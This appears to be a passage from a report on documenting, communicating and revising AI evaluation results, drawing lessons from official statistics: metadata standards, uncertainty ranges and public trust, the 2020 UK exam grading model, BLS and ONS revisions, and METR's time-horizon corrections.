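*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel et al., 2026) covers far more results in much less depth. It combines Every Eval Ever's records with descriptions of the benchmarks, and includes 5,816 models. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary at random, was missing from 93.9%. Where a developer and an outsider had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the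 basic settings on average and the developers' contained none.

These figures probably overstate how secretive developers are. The database takes many results from leaderboards and papers, and a setting that its contributors didn't extract looks the same as one that nobody published. Outsiders who upload machine-readable logs also have an advantage, because software can copy their settings automatically. The finding that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of its documentation, or about three fields out of 28, is weaker still. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks were matched to a description, so the median benchmark was probably an unmatched one.

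Reed and colleagues' close reading is better evidence of what developers choose to publish, although it covers only three reports. The database better shows what someone looking up a score will find, which is usually very little. Outsiders seldom supply what is missing, since only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

### A complete record for one invented score

Suppose an evaluator asks Larch 3, an invented model, 2,000 medical questions. Twenty replies time out, and an AI judge passes 1,802 of the other 1,980, or 91.0%. Doctors then check 400 randomly chosen replies, rejecting 16 that the judge passed and accepting 4 that it rejected. The judge therefore passed a net 12 too many, or 3% of the sample, so the difference estimator lowers the score by 3 points, to 88.0%.

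The table gives a record for this score and compares it with the two formats that document individual results. "Optional" means that the format has a place for the entry but does not require it, and "No" means that the format has no dedicated question or field for it.

| Field | Entry | STREAM | Every Eval Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 88.0% of replies safe, by the standards of a panel of doctors | Yes | Yes |
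| Model version | Larch 3, version of 2 June 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Prompt and settings | The question alone, with no worked examples; temperature 0.7 | Yes | Optional |
| Tools | None, and no web access | Yes | Optional |
| Questions and runs | 2,000 questions, one run each | Yes | Optional |
| Judge | Alder 2, version of 9 May 2026, corrected with 400 random checks by doctors | Yes | Optional |
| Exclusions | 20 time-outs; counting them as unsafe would give 87.1% | **No** | **No** |
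| Error | ±2.4 points at 95% confidence, allowing for the choice of questions and of checked replies but not for differences between doctors | Yes | Optional |
| Variants tried | The developer tried four and chose one before this test | **No** | **No** |
| Funding and control | The developer paid a fixed fee and saw the result 14 days early | **No** | Partly: whether the evaluator is independent |
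| Vintage | Version 1, 14 September 2026; provisional, with 200 more checks to come | **No** | Partly: dates and corrections |
| Known limits | English only; doctors from one country; not comparable with scores from before May 2026, when the judge changed | Partly | **No** |

Both formats record the technical settings well. Most of the entries they lack would show whether a developer had improved a score without changing the model, by dropping awkward replies, trying several variants or hiring a friendly evaluator. A contributor could put this information in Every Eval Ever's field for additional details, but a developer with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer it. A certifier who adopts either format should add compulsory fields for exclusions, variants and funding.

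### Stock phrases and secret questions

Long forms take staff time, and even a fully completed one may go unread. Eurostat has standard indicators for how much of its metadata an office has filled in and how often people consult it, and the second is a useful check on the first.

It is also easy to complete a record with stock phrases. France's report on its 2011 census assesses the accuracy of 37 variables. For usual residence, sex and age, it repeats the sentence that there are "no particular reasons for data unreliability". This may well be true of sex and age, but a reader can't tell whether anybody checked. The entry on employment status is much better because it explains how the office adjusted people's own descriptions to fit the international definition of unemployment, and warns that the figures are reliable only by region and sex.

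An AI developer could easily write that it "followed standard prompting practice" in every report. Asking for a number or a consequence makes it harder to reuse stock wording. In the Larch 3 record, the entry on exclusions gives what the score would be if the time-outs counted as unsafe, which has to be calculated for each evaluation and can't be copied from last year's form.

Statistical offices save some effort by writing each shared entry once and reusing it in several reports. AI evaluators can save more, because software can copy the model version, settings and dates from the test logs. Ghosh and colleagues note that people have seldom adopted documentation they must fill in by hand, so automation could also encourage adoption. It would leave staff more time to describe the known limits, which software can't do for them.

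Publishing test questions lets developers train models on the answers. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Published questions about weapons could also help criminals. But keeping questions secret can leave readers with almost no basis for judging the results. Anthropic's report on Claude 4 included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues point out that readers couldn't tell whether these required planning or only recalling facts.

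Statistical offices mark the values they withhold. In SDMX, a suppression flag shows that a value is missing on purpose, and a separate list of confidentiality codes includes reasons, such as one firm dominating the total. An AI evaluator can mark what it withholds in the same way. It can also publish one sample question with the dangerous details removed, which reveals much less to a developer than the whole set would. For anything that must stay secret, McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and printing that body's statement in the report. Readers then have to trust that body, so the record should name it and describe what it saw.

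### Serving experts and everyone else

Under SIMS, offices draw two reports from one set of entries. The producer report has 72 sub-headings and helps statisticians find and fix problems. The user report has 56 and helps people decide whether a figure suits their purpose. The reports share 48 sub-headings, and an office can use the same text for these in both, which also stops the reports from contradicting each other.

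Even user reports are hard for most people to read. Eurostat acknowledges that the reports' readers range from central banks to the general public, and lets whoever writes the report choose the level of detail. Offices therefore also publish short explanations of their terms. Banco de España's *Provisional data* (2025), for instance, explains that provisional data may still change because they are within the period for ordinary revisions.

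Evaluation Cards applies the same idea to AI. Its research view lists each missing setting by name. Its summary view, which visitors see first, replaces the list with the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." The project interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, and their feedback was mostly positive, but specialists' approval is weak evidence that the general public would understand the cards. The project plans to test systematically how well people can use them.

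For Larch 3, a summary might read: "Doctors would probably rate about 88% of the model's replies to medical questions as safe. The developer paid for the test, which was in English only. The score may change when the doctors finish their checks." The summary would link to the full record.

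## Telling the public how sure a figure is, and what that does to trust

The short summary for Larch 3 gives its score as "about 88%", although the full record has a margin of 2.4 points either way. The writer of such a summary may be tempted to leave the margin out for fear of making the score look unreliable. Statistical offices share this worry. The UK Code requires them to explain uncertainty prominently, but the Office for Statistics Regulation, in *Public confidence and use of statistics* (2026), found that their practice had improved and was still inconsistent. Several experiments have tested whether being open about uncertainty reduces trust in a figure or its producer.

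### Ranges and vague warnings

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in the UK. In one of them, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, such as 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a warning that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a scale from 1 to 7, trust in the figure averaged 4.5 for the figure alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the warning. The small drop for the range could have been due to chance.

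The researchers then pooled their four online experiments. The table gives the change each message caused in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual answers typically vary.

| Outcome | Range in figures | Warning in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

An effect of 0.15 is small. If answers follow a bell curve, a random reader who saw the range will trust the figure less than a random reader who didn't about 54% of the time, against 50% if the range had no effect. The same comparison for the warning in words gives about 65%.

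The comparison isn't quite fair, because the range is more precise than the verbal statement. Readers can see from the range that the unemployment figure is unlikely to be wrong by more than about 5%, but they have to guess how much "somewhat higher or lower" means. Van der Bles and colleagues did not test a precise statement in words, such as "unlikely to be wrong by more than 5%", so their results show that vague statements of uncertainty reduce trust, but not that precise verbal ones would too.

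Putting "estimated" or "around" before a figure in an article also didn't make readers think it was more uncertain than the bare number. Readers would probably overlook the "about" in Larch 3's summary too.

The best way to write the numbers is less clear. Among 1,200 people who read about a fall in unemployment, "116,000 (±99,000)" significantly lowered trust in the figure, but "116,000 (range between 17,000 and 215,000)" did not, although both give the same range. In the next experiment, 1,050 people chosen to match the UK population read about migration, and neither format significantly lowered trust. People with negative views of immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but reacted to the uncertainty much as everyone else did.

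The most realistic test ran on the BBC News website in October 2019. Readers of an article about the labour market saw the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain and had no significant effect on trust in it or in the statisticians. A slight loss of trust is still possible, because the 1,531 participants were volunteers who already trusted the statisticians, and with about 510 of them per version, a direct comparison would have had only about a two-in-three chance of detecting a drop as small as the pooled 0.15.

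In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) found much the same for Covid figures in an international experiment with 10,519 people. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in its source. In a separate study, a vague warning of uncertainty lowered both.

Being open about uncertainty did not significantly increase trust in any of the five UK experiments, so publishing ranges probably won't make a statistics office more trusted.

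### Whether readers understand the range

A better reason to publish a range is to help readers judge how far to rely on a figure. Galvão and Mitchell (2022), in *Communicating Data Uncertainty*, tested this in two waves of a randomised online experiment on UK gross domestic product (GDP), which the ONS often revises but usually announces as a single growth rate. A control group saw only the single number, and other groups also saw its uncertainty described in words or in figures.

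Most people already knew that GDP figures are uncertain, so a statistical office that leaves out the range hides less than it might think. But people lacked a sense of how uncertain the figures are. Giving them numerical information about the uncertainty brought their expectations closer to objective estimates of the error and did not reduce their trust in the office. An earlier study, Galvão, Mitchell and Runge (2019), combined an experiment on the public with a survey of experts.

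In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues showed some of their 877 participants an unemployment range half as wide as the real one, and others a range twice as wide. The width made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. Few readers know whether 142,000 is a wide range for a count of the unemployed, because they have nothing to compare it with. Galvão and Mitchell asked people to put probabilities on possible values, which may have made them use the range more carefully than someone skimming the news would. For ordinary readers, a range probably needs a sentence explaining what it rules out, for example whether it rules out a rise in unemployment when the headline reports a fall.

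### How far the public trusts the ONS

These experiments measured trust immediately after people read one text. NatCen's *Public Confidence in Official Statistics* gives a longer-term picture for Britain, based on a survey of 2,364 adults in late 2023. Of those who gave an opinion, 87% trusted the ONS, 85% trusted its statistics and 72% agreed that its statistics were free from political interference. Only 32% thought the government presents official figures honestly, and 25% thought newspapers do. Among people who distrusted ONS statistics, the most common reason was that politicians misrepresent them.

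People were more suspicious when the survey asked about particular statistics. Only 56% thought employment statistics were free from interference, and 53% thought the same of crime statistics. A general question about trust can therefore overstate how much people will trust a specific figure.

Nonresponse may also have biased the survey's own results. Only 21.2% of households responded, and people who distrust official statistics may be less willing to fill in a questionnaire about them. NatCen weighted the answers to match the population by age, education and other characteristics, but it couldn't weight by trust. If only 70% of the people who didn't respond trust the ONS, the true figure is about 74%. Comparisons between years are safer, provided that the same kinds of people don't respond each time. Trust in the ONS was much the same as in 2021, while trust in the government, Parliament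 and the police fell. In the UK Statistics Authority's *Public confidence in official statistics*, the Authority's chair, Sir Robert Chote, welcomed the result but said that it might change, given the difficulties the statistical system had faced since.

Among respondents who had never heard of the ONS, 72% said they trusted it. Since they can't have been judging its record, they may have been expressing a general attitude to public bodies or giving the answer that seemed polite.

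### Whether anyone notices a badge

Most people won't read a survey's methods, and the UK's badge for accredited statistics is meant to make that unnecessary. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether the general public notices the badge, understands it or trusts a figure more because of it.

The nearest evidence comes from work by the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) on replacing the old label, "National Statistics". OSR's *What's in a name?* had found that users did not understand the label well, and some couldn't tell whether "national" referred to geography or importance. OSR's *Clarifying National Statistics* (2023) tested alternatives with six users of statistics, eight outside stakeholders and 21 government analysts. Participants liked the words "official" and "accredited", and a statement that an independent regulator had reviewed the figures reassured them. They were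 sceptical when producers declared their own compliance, and asked for evidence.

These people already worked with statistics or took an interest in them. In NatCen's survey, 56% of respondents had not heard of OSR, so many readers would not know whose approval the badge represents.

The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) also considered badges for official statistics that it had not accredited, but dropped the idea after a consultation that received 51 responses (*Futureproofing the Code of Practice for Statistics*, 2024). Producers liked the proposal, but most users and other outsiders did not answer the question, and three organisations warned against badges without independent checks. Readers might have taken a badge meaning "official" to mean "approved". OSR now requires written labels for unaccredited official statistics, and introduced a new badge for accredited statistics in June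 2024.

An AI certifier could easily create the same confusion by giving similar badges to developers who promise to follow a standard and developers whose results it has checked. It could test for this before launch by repeating the BBC experiment, showing some readers a score with the badge and others the same score without it. The test should include a poor result that qualifies for the badge, for example because the evaluator measured a weak model well. If the badge makes readers think better of the model, they have misunderstood what the certifier approved.

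### The exam grades of 2020

In 2020 a statistical model lost the British public's confidence within days, although it had passed many of its developers' checks. Covid had forced the UK to cancel its summer exams, so Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, needed another way to award A-level grades, which decide many university places. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. Ofqual's model combined the rankings with the school's past results and the pupils' earlier attainment.

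According to *A-Levels 2020* (2020), by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, the model ignored teachers' estimated grades where a school had more than 15 entries in a subject. It used those grades unchanged where a school had five or fewer. Small classes are more common in private schools, so the rule tended to favour their pupils even though it took no account of school type.

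Ofqual lowered 39.1% of about 700,000 teacher-estimated grades and raised 2.2%, The Guardian reported. After an outcry, the government let pupils keep their teachers' estimates unless the model had given them a higher grade, according to the BBC's *A-levels and GCSEs*. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also abandoned the related models they had used.

The Department for Education's *Misleading A level claims debunked* (2020) defended the model by arguing that it affected pupils from all socio-economic backgrounds to broadly the same extent. OSR later reviewed all four models in *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) and reported that the regulators' analyses showed no widening of the gaps between groups.

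An invented example shows why this didn't satisfy people. Two schools each have 20 pupils taking history, and each has usually had two A grades a year. This year, four pupils at the first school would have earned an A in the exam, and none at the second. A model based on past results awards two at each. The total and the average for schools of this kind are correct, but two pupils at the first school have lost an A they would have earned, and two at the second have received one they wouldn't have. A statistical office can accept errors that cancel out, as with the miscoded nurses and care workers in Germany, because it publishes only the totals, whereas Ofqual was sending each pupil a grade.

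Exams make mistakes about individuals too. A pupil may be ill on the day or revise the wrong topic. But pupils sitting an exam can affect their results, whereas the model's grades depended partly on how earlier pupils at the same school had done. OSR also thought familiarity helped. Examiners use statistics to set grade boundaries every year, but people accept this as part of an established system.

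OSR found that the regulators' staff had acted with honesty and integrity, and that the task would have been difficult for any model. It also found that different choices might have helped. The regulators had checked results mainly in aggregate, with little human review of individual grades before release, and had relied on appeals to catch errors. They could have predicted that newspapers would find pupils whose grades fell far below their teachers' estimates. They had not published the full method in advance. HEPI reports that Ofqual's head, Sally Collier, admitted that publishing it would have let schools calculate their grades early. Ofqual consulted widely and received more than 12,000 responses. But where regulators tested public acceptability, they mostly asked about how grades would be calculated, not how the calculation would affect individuals.

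The Royal Statistical Society, which had requested the review, thought the regulators relied too heavily on a model to estimate individual grades and that the ceiling on grade inflation was too low. But in *RSS calls for more clarity on 2021 exam grade plans* (2021), it criticised the next year's plans for being too vague about how statistics would help check schools' grades. Publishing a range for each grade wouldn't have solved the problem in 2020, since universities would still have had to decide whether to admit someone whose grade was "between A and C".

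### From exam grades to guidance for models

OSR drew 41 lessons from the review and, as Mulligan describes in *QCovid® case study*, tested them on QCovid, a model that predicted people's risk of catching Covid and dying from it. Researchers built QCovid from the health records of more than eight million people and checked it on two million others. The health service then used it to add people at high risk to a list for early vaccination and advice to stay at home. The lesson about appeals mattered less for QCovid, because the advice was voluntary and people could take themselves off the list. OSR added one lesson, about how often to update a model's data. This had not arisen in the review, because the model examined there was meant for a single summer.

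Mulligan concludes that the lessons held up well. But OSR already knew that the public had accepted QCovid, so this was a weak test of whether the lessons can predict acceptance. The stakes also differed, since QCovid moved people up the vaccine queue and the exam model took university places away. A harder test would be to apply the lessons to several models before release and record a prediction of whether the public will accept each one.

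The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) put these lessons into its *Guidance for Models*, which asks anyone building or using a model to consider trustworthiness, quality and value from the start. Emily Barrington, OSR's head of data and methods, argues that the guidance also suits AI, which she describes as complex statistical modelling. That is fair for a system that scores or ranks people. An average safety score for such a system can hide errors in individual cases, as the exam model's totals did, so a certifier should also examine the worst individual cases before release.

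### Trust that is well placed

The exam regulators acted honestly and lost the public's trust, while some people trust the ONS without having heard of it. Trust is what people feel or do, and a person or institution is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on trust in 2002, argues that we should aim for well-placed trust, which means trusting the trustworthy but not the rest.

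She starts from the fact that trust is something other people give, so an institution can't decide to have more of it. But it can be competent, honest and reliable, and offer evidence of this that people can check. Releasing huge amounts of information isn't enough if nobody can use it to judge whether the institution deserves trust. The UK Code fits this view, since its first principle is trustworthiness rather than trust.

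Trust in official statistics has economic value, but more trust isn't always better. Argentines who stopped believing INDEC's inflation figures were right to do so, and a campaign to restore their confidence in those figures would have harmed them.

Being trustworthy doesn't guarantee trust. *Levels of Public Trust*, a literature review by Holly Rodgers published by the Office for Statistics Regulation, describes research suggesting that people may not notice good performance where distrust of government is widespread. It also describes an experiment on data sharing in which the choice of organisation mattered more to people than the purpose or the rules. An unfamiliar AI certifier with excellent procedures might therefore persuade fewer people than a familiar one with poor procedures. Few members of the public will inspect a certifier's procedures themselves, so journalists, academics and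 rival developers need to be able to check its work for them.

O'Neill's distinction also changes how to read the experiments. Readers who trust an uncertain figure a little less after seeing its range have responded sensibly. A better measure of success would be whether people trust precise figures more than imprecise ones. By that measure, a range on its own did poorly, because doubling its width hardly changed what readers thought.

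### Overlapping scores on a leaderboard

Suppose an evaluator gives three invented models the same 1,000 programming tasks and publishes this leaderboard:

| Rank | Model | Tasks solved | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rowan | 84.0% | 81.7% to 86.3% |
| 2 | Hazel | 81.0% | 78.6% to 83.4% |
| 3 | Aspen | 78.5% | 76.0% to 81.0% |

The experiments support giving the best estimate with its range and avoiding vague phrases such as "results may vary". They tested official figures and Covid statistics, so readers may react differently to a company describing its own product. The range should also cover the main sources of error, including mistakes by any AI judge.

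Rowan's range overlaps Hazel's, but this doesn't mean that the two models are equally good, as many readers would conclude. Two ranges overlap whenever the gap between the scores is smaller than the two margins added together, which here is 2.3 + 2.4, or 4.7 points. The margin for the gap itself is smaller, √(2.3² + 2.4²) or about 3.3 points, because two independent errors are seldom both large and in opposite directions. A lead of 4 points would therefore be statistically significant even though the ranges overlapped.

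Rowan leads by only 3 points, but both models attempted the same tasks, so the evaluator can also use the tasks on which they differed. If only Rowan solved b of the n tasks and only Hazel solved c, then:

standard error of the gap = √{[(b + c)/n − ((b − c)/n)²] / n}

Tasks that both models solved, or both failed, don't affect the gap. Here are two sets of results that would produce the same leaderboard:

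| Solved only by Rowan | Solved only by Hazel | Rowan's lead | 95% range for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 3.0 points | 1.4 to 4.6 points |
| 160 | 130 | 3.0 points | −0.3 to 6.3 points |

With 50 and 20, there is good evidence that Rowan would also do better on similar tasks. With 160 and 130, the lead could be luck. The leaderboard doesn't show which is true, so the evaluator should publish a range for the gap, or the task-by-task results that others need to calculate one. For the public, it would be enough to say, "Rowan's lead over Hazel may be due to chance."

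Ranks hide this doubt, but sorting models into bands instead can also mislead. Suppose the models' successes are unrelated, as in the case with 160 and 130. The evaluator can't tell whether Rowan is better than Hazel, or Hazel better than Aspen, but Rowan's lead of 5.5 points over Aspen is too large to put down to chance. Putting all three in one band hides that difference, while drawing a line on either side of Hazel suggests a difference that the evidence doesn't support. Fixed bands, such as "80% or more", make more sense when a buyer has a minimum requirement.

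It would be more accurate to give each model a range of possible ranks, with Rowan at 1 to 2, Hazel at 1 to 3 and Aspen at 2 to 3. On a longer leaderboard, the evaluator also has to allow for the number of comparisons. Twenty models make 190 pairs, and if all twenty were equally good, testing each pair at the usual 5% level would wrongly show one model ahead in nine or ten pairs on average. The evaluator should therefore use a stricter test before announcing that one model has beaten another.

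## Revising on a schedule and correcting mistakes

Even a leaderboard with well-chosen ranges will change after publication, because more human checks come in, the evaluator alters the test, or somebody finds a bug. Statistical offices change their figures for similar reasons, and their revision policies set out in advance what users can expect in each case.

### What a revision policy promises

Eurostat's *Data revision policy* separates routine revisions, which add late data, from major revisions, which bring in new methods, definitions or infrequent sources such as a census. Unscheduled revisions usually correct errors. The table combines Eurostat's promises with advice from the revisions chapter of the IMF's manual on quarterly national accounts. A vintage is the version of a figure as it stood on a given publication date.

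| | Later data | Change of method | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Dates fixed in advance | Planned well ahead | As soon as the office can fix it |
| Notice | Release calendar | Warning, with the likely effect if known | Impossible before discovery, prompt afterwards |
| Explanation | Size and cause of the change | Reasons for the new method and its effects | What went wrong and which figures it affected |
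| Old figures | Earlier vintages stay available | Old series recalculated as far back as possible | Wrong and corrected figures side by side |

Statistical agencies can't schedule errors in advance, so they need deadlines for correcting them. If Eurostat finds a mistake in the headline figure of a news release, it corrects the release immediately, contacts the journalists who received it and marks the new version "revised". It allows up to 30 working days to correct less serious errors. The Office for National Statistics reports corrections in a banner at the top of the affected publication.

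A statistical office could avoid most routine revisions by waiting for all the data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Revisions* says the bureau publishes before then because its users want the earliest possible look at the labour market.

### How US payroll figures change

BLS bases its monthly count of jobs on a sample of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. It has only 10 to 16 days to collect their answers before it publishes a first estimate. Horrigan reports in *BLS revisions to payroll data are concerning* that about 60% of the sample now responds in time, down from around 70% before the pandemic. BLS keeps collecting answers and publishes a second estimate one month later and a third the month after that. It then doesn't change the figure until the annual benchmark revision.

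The headline figures are also seasonally adjusted. The raw number of jobs fell by 1,066,000 in July 2025, but it falls every July, partly because schools close. The seasonal factors BLS was using implied a normal July fall of about 1,139,000, so BLS reported a rise of 73,000. BLS re-estimates these factors every month using the latest data, so an adjusted figure can change even if no employer sends in a new answer.

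Both causes contributed to the 258,000 jobs that BLS removed from its May and June estimates on 1 August 2025. The FRED Blog's *Revisions to BLS employment data* (2025), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, separated them. Late answers change the raw figures, so any remaining change in the adjusted figures comes from the seasonal factors. The same subtraction works for each month, using the revisions published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics:

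| Month | Late answers | Seasonal factors | Total revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | −28,000 | −97,000 | −125,000 |
| June | −154,000 | +21,000 | −133,000 |
| Both | −182,000 | −76,000 | −258,000 |

Most of May's revision came from the seasonal factors, but late reports account for more than all of June's. Horrigan attributes about 40% of the June revision to late reports from state and local government education.

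The revision lowered the estimate of total employment in June by 0.16%, from 159,724,000 to 159,466,000, but it cut estimated job growth over the two months by 89%, from 291,000 to 33,000. Monthly growth is a small difference between two very large numbers, so a tiny percentage error in either number can be larger than the growth itself. The revision therefore matters much more to a central banker deciding whether to cut interest rates than to someone who only wants to know how many Americans have jobs.

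The annual benchmark revision, which brings the March estimate into line with insurance records, can be even larger. For March 2025, BLS published a preliminary revision of −911,000. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) gives the final revision as −862,000, or −0.5%. No benchmark revision in the previous ten years had exceeded 0.3%.

BLS can't tell from a March count exactly when the gap opened. It adjusts the 11 months before March and the nine months after in proportion (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Spread evenly over a year, a gap of 862,000 jobs lowers average job growth by about 72,000 a month.

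The latest benchmark revision is much smaller. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National) Summary* (2026) put it at −79,000 jobs, or −0.1%, for March 2026. BLS announced this estimate on 28 August but won't change the official series until it publishes the final figure in February 2027.

### Reading a revisions triangle

A revisions triangle records every vintage in one table. This one gives the monthly change in US payroll jobs in 2025, in thousands:

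| Release | April | May | June | July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 177 | | | |
| June | 147 | 139 | | |
| July | 158 | 144 | 147 | |
| August | 158 | 19 | 14 | 73 |
| September | 158 | 19 | −13 | 79 |

Each row shows what a reader knew after that release. The July row suggests steady hiring, and the August row suggests that hiring had almost stopped in May. Each column shows how the estimate for one month changed. June, for example, went from a gain of 147,000 jobs to a loss of 13,000. The diagonal from 177 to 73 contains the first estimates, which get the most attention from users.

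Anyone judging a past decision needs the row the decision-maker had. A central bank that kept interest rates unchanged in mid-July 2025 was looking at 158, 144 and 147, so it would be unfair to criticise it using the September row. If an office overwrites its old figures, nobody can look up what the decision-maker saw.

### Measuring bias and reliability

A revision is the later estimate minus the earlier one. The mean revision is the average of these differences, and a mean far from zero is a sign of bias in the early estimates. The mean absolute revision ignores the plus and minus signs, so it measures how far an early estimate typically moves. Here is an invented series of job growth, in thousands:

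| Month | First estimate | Later estimate | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | +10 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | −20 |
| 4 | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| 5 | 90 | 80 | −10 |
| 6 | 70 | 50 | −20 |

The six revisions add up to −60, so the mean revision is −10. Their absolute values add up to 120, so the mean absolute revision is 20. The first estimates were typically off by 20,000 jobs and were 10,000 too high on average.

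Chance could produce a mean of −10 over six months even if the estimates were unbiased. To test this, statisticians divide the mean revision by its standard error. The revisions have a standard deviation of 21.9, so the standard error is 21.9/√6, or 8.9, and the ratio is −1.1. With six observations, the ratio would have to be above about 2.6 or below about −2.6 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so this series gives no good evidence of bias. This simple test assumes the revisions are independent. If neighbouring months tend to be revised in the same direction, the standard error has to be larger.

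For US payrolls since 2003, the mean revision from the first to the third estimate is +8,000 jobs, and the mean absolute revision is 51,000. The first estimates have therefore been close to unbiased but not very precise. The revisions to May and June 2025 (−120,000 and −160,000 by the third estimate) were two to three times the average size.

The 2025 revisions were downward, as President Trump had complained. The third estimate was lower than the first in all ten months of 2025 that have both, by an average of 57,000. The standard error is about 17,000, so the bias is significant by the simple test.

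But this doesn't point to manipulation. In 2021, as the economy recovered from Covid, the mean revision was +159,000. Upjohn Institute's *Payroll employment revisions indicate a slowing labor market* notes that large downward revisions often come when the labour market turns down, as in September 2008. Revisions in the same year can share a cause, so ten of them are weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Picking out the most suspicious year from two decades is also the same mistake as a developer publishing only its best score. A run of revisions in one direction is still a good reason for BLS to look for faults in its methods.

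### The error in UK producer prices

In March 2025 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found a different kind of problem in its Producer Price Index, which tracks the prices manufacturers pay and charge. In November 2020 it had started updating the index's weights every year. It should have updated the base prices too, but the ONS says its system kept comparing every price with its 2010 level.

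Suppose manufacturers now sell equal amounts, by value, of two products. At the start of this year, the first cost twice as much as in 2010 and the second cost the same as in 2010. During the year, the first falls in price by 10% and the second rises by 10%, so inflation should be zero. An index with 2010 prices set to 100 starts the year at 150, the average of 200 and 100, and ends it at 145, the average of 180 and 110. The index wrongly shows a fall of 3.3%, because the product that had doubled in price counts twice as much as the other.

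An analyst discovered the error while preparing improvements to the system. On 21 March, five days before the next release, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) paused publication of its producer price statistics. In *Pausing of Producer Prices publications*, the ONS told users that the error mainly affected producer price inflation in 2022 and 2023 and did not affect consumer prices. In May, the ONS itself asked the regulator to suspend the accreditation of these statistics.

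The ONS later published the wrong and corrected series together. The corrections raised average annual inflation in the prices manufacturers charge from 2.9% to 3.2% for the period from January 2015 to June 2025. Together, they lowered the July 2022 peak from 19.6% to 18.0%. Fixing the base prices alone had raised that peak to 20.1%, and the ONS included this figure in the "indicative" data it published in September. Correcting a second error, in the weights, then brought it down to 18.0%. It was sensible to label the September data as indicative, because the first correction had moved the July 2022 figure further from its final value.

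The ONS handled the discovery of the error well by stopping publication, explaining the fault and letting users compare the two series. It had done less well beforehand, as the error lasted more than four years. Heys acknowledged in *Suspension of the accredited official statistics status for producer price indices* that the regulator had raised concerns about the outdated production system in 2023.

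### How METR revised its time horizons

METR, the AI evaluator, has both changed its method for calculating its best-known figures, the time horizons of AI models, and corrected a mistake in them. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time, where length is how long the task takes a human expert. METR gives the model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve for its chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

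METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that in January 2026 METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, bringing the total to 228. The estimated time horizon of GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214 (55%), while that of a version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 (57%). Across the seven models for which METR lists old and new estimates, the mean revision is only +4%, but the mean absolute revision is 30%.

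Neither of these two measures shows the most important pattern. Estimates for the older models fell and those for the newer ones rose, which made progress look faster. Since 2023, the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 165 days by the old estimates and every 131 days by the new ones. METR published both rates and admitted that the new tasks slightly changed the quantity it was estimating. A statistical office would call the new estimates a new series. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available, and used old estimates for the earliest models when it fitted the long-run trend.

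The correction came on 3 March. METR's software had included a penalty that made the fitted curves slightly too flat. The curve's steepness, β, matters because of this relationship:

50% horizon = 80% horizon × 4^(1/β)

Suppose a model has an 80% chance of completing a four-hour task. Its 50% horizon is about 10 hours if β is 1.5, but 16 hours if β is 1, because the curve is flatter. The real effect was smaller, with METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reporting that removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, at about 14.5 hours before the correction and 12 hours after.

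METR also examined how other reasonable choices would change its estimates. Fitting a different curve would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would reduce the horizon of Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7. The choice of tasks matters most, and often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. The correction was therefore small compared with the uncertainty METR had already published.

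METR had to fix the mistake once it knew about it. Choosing between reasonable curves is different, because an evaluator who has seen the results could pick the curve that gives the answer it prefers. Evaluators therefore need to announce changes of method in advance, and ideally choose the new method before they test the next model.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has a dated log that includes the correction, along with both versions of the estimates, the data and the code. It also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. But METR says only that it will update the page "periodically", so users don't know when to expect the next change.

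### Leaderboards that change their methods

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, also keeps a public log, the *Leaderboard Changelog*. It describes two changes Arena made in autumn 2026 to how it scores AI agents. Arena renamed its Bash Recovery score Bash Reliability. The score used to measure how quickly an agent recovered after a failed computer command, and now measures how often commands fail. The Steerability score used to measure whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. It now covers every turn that Arena can judge, so a model also gets credit for avoiding the mistake.

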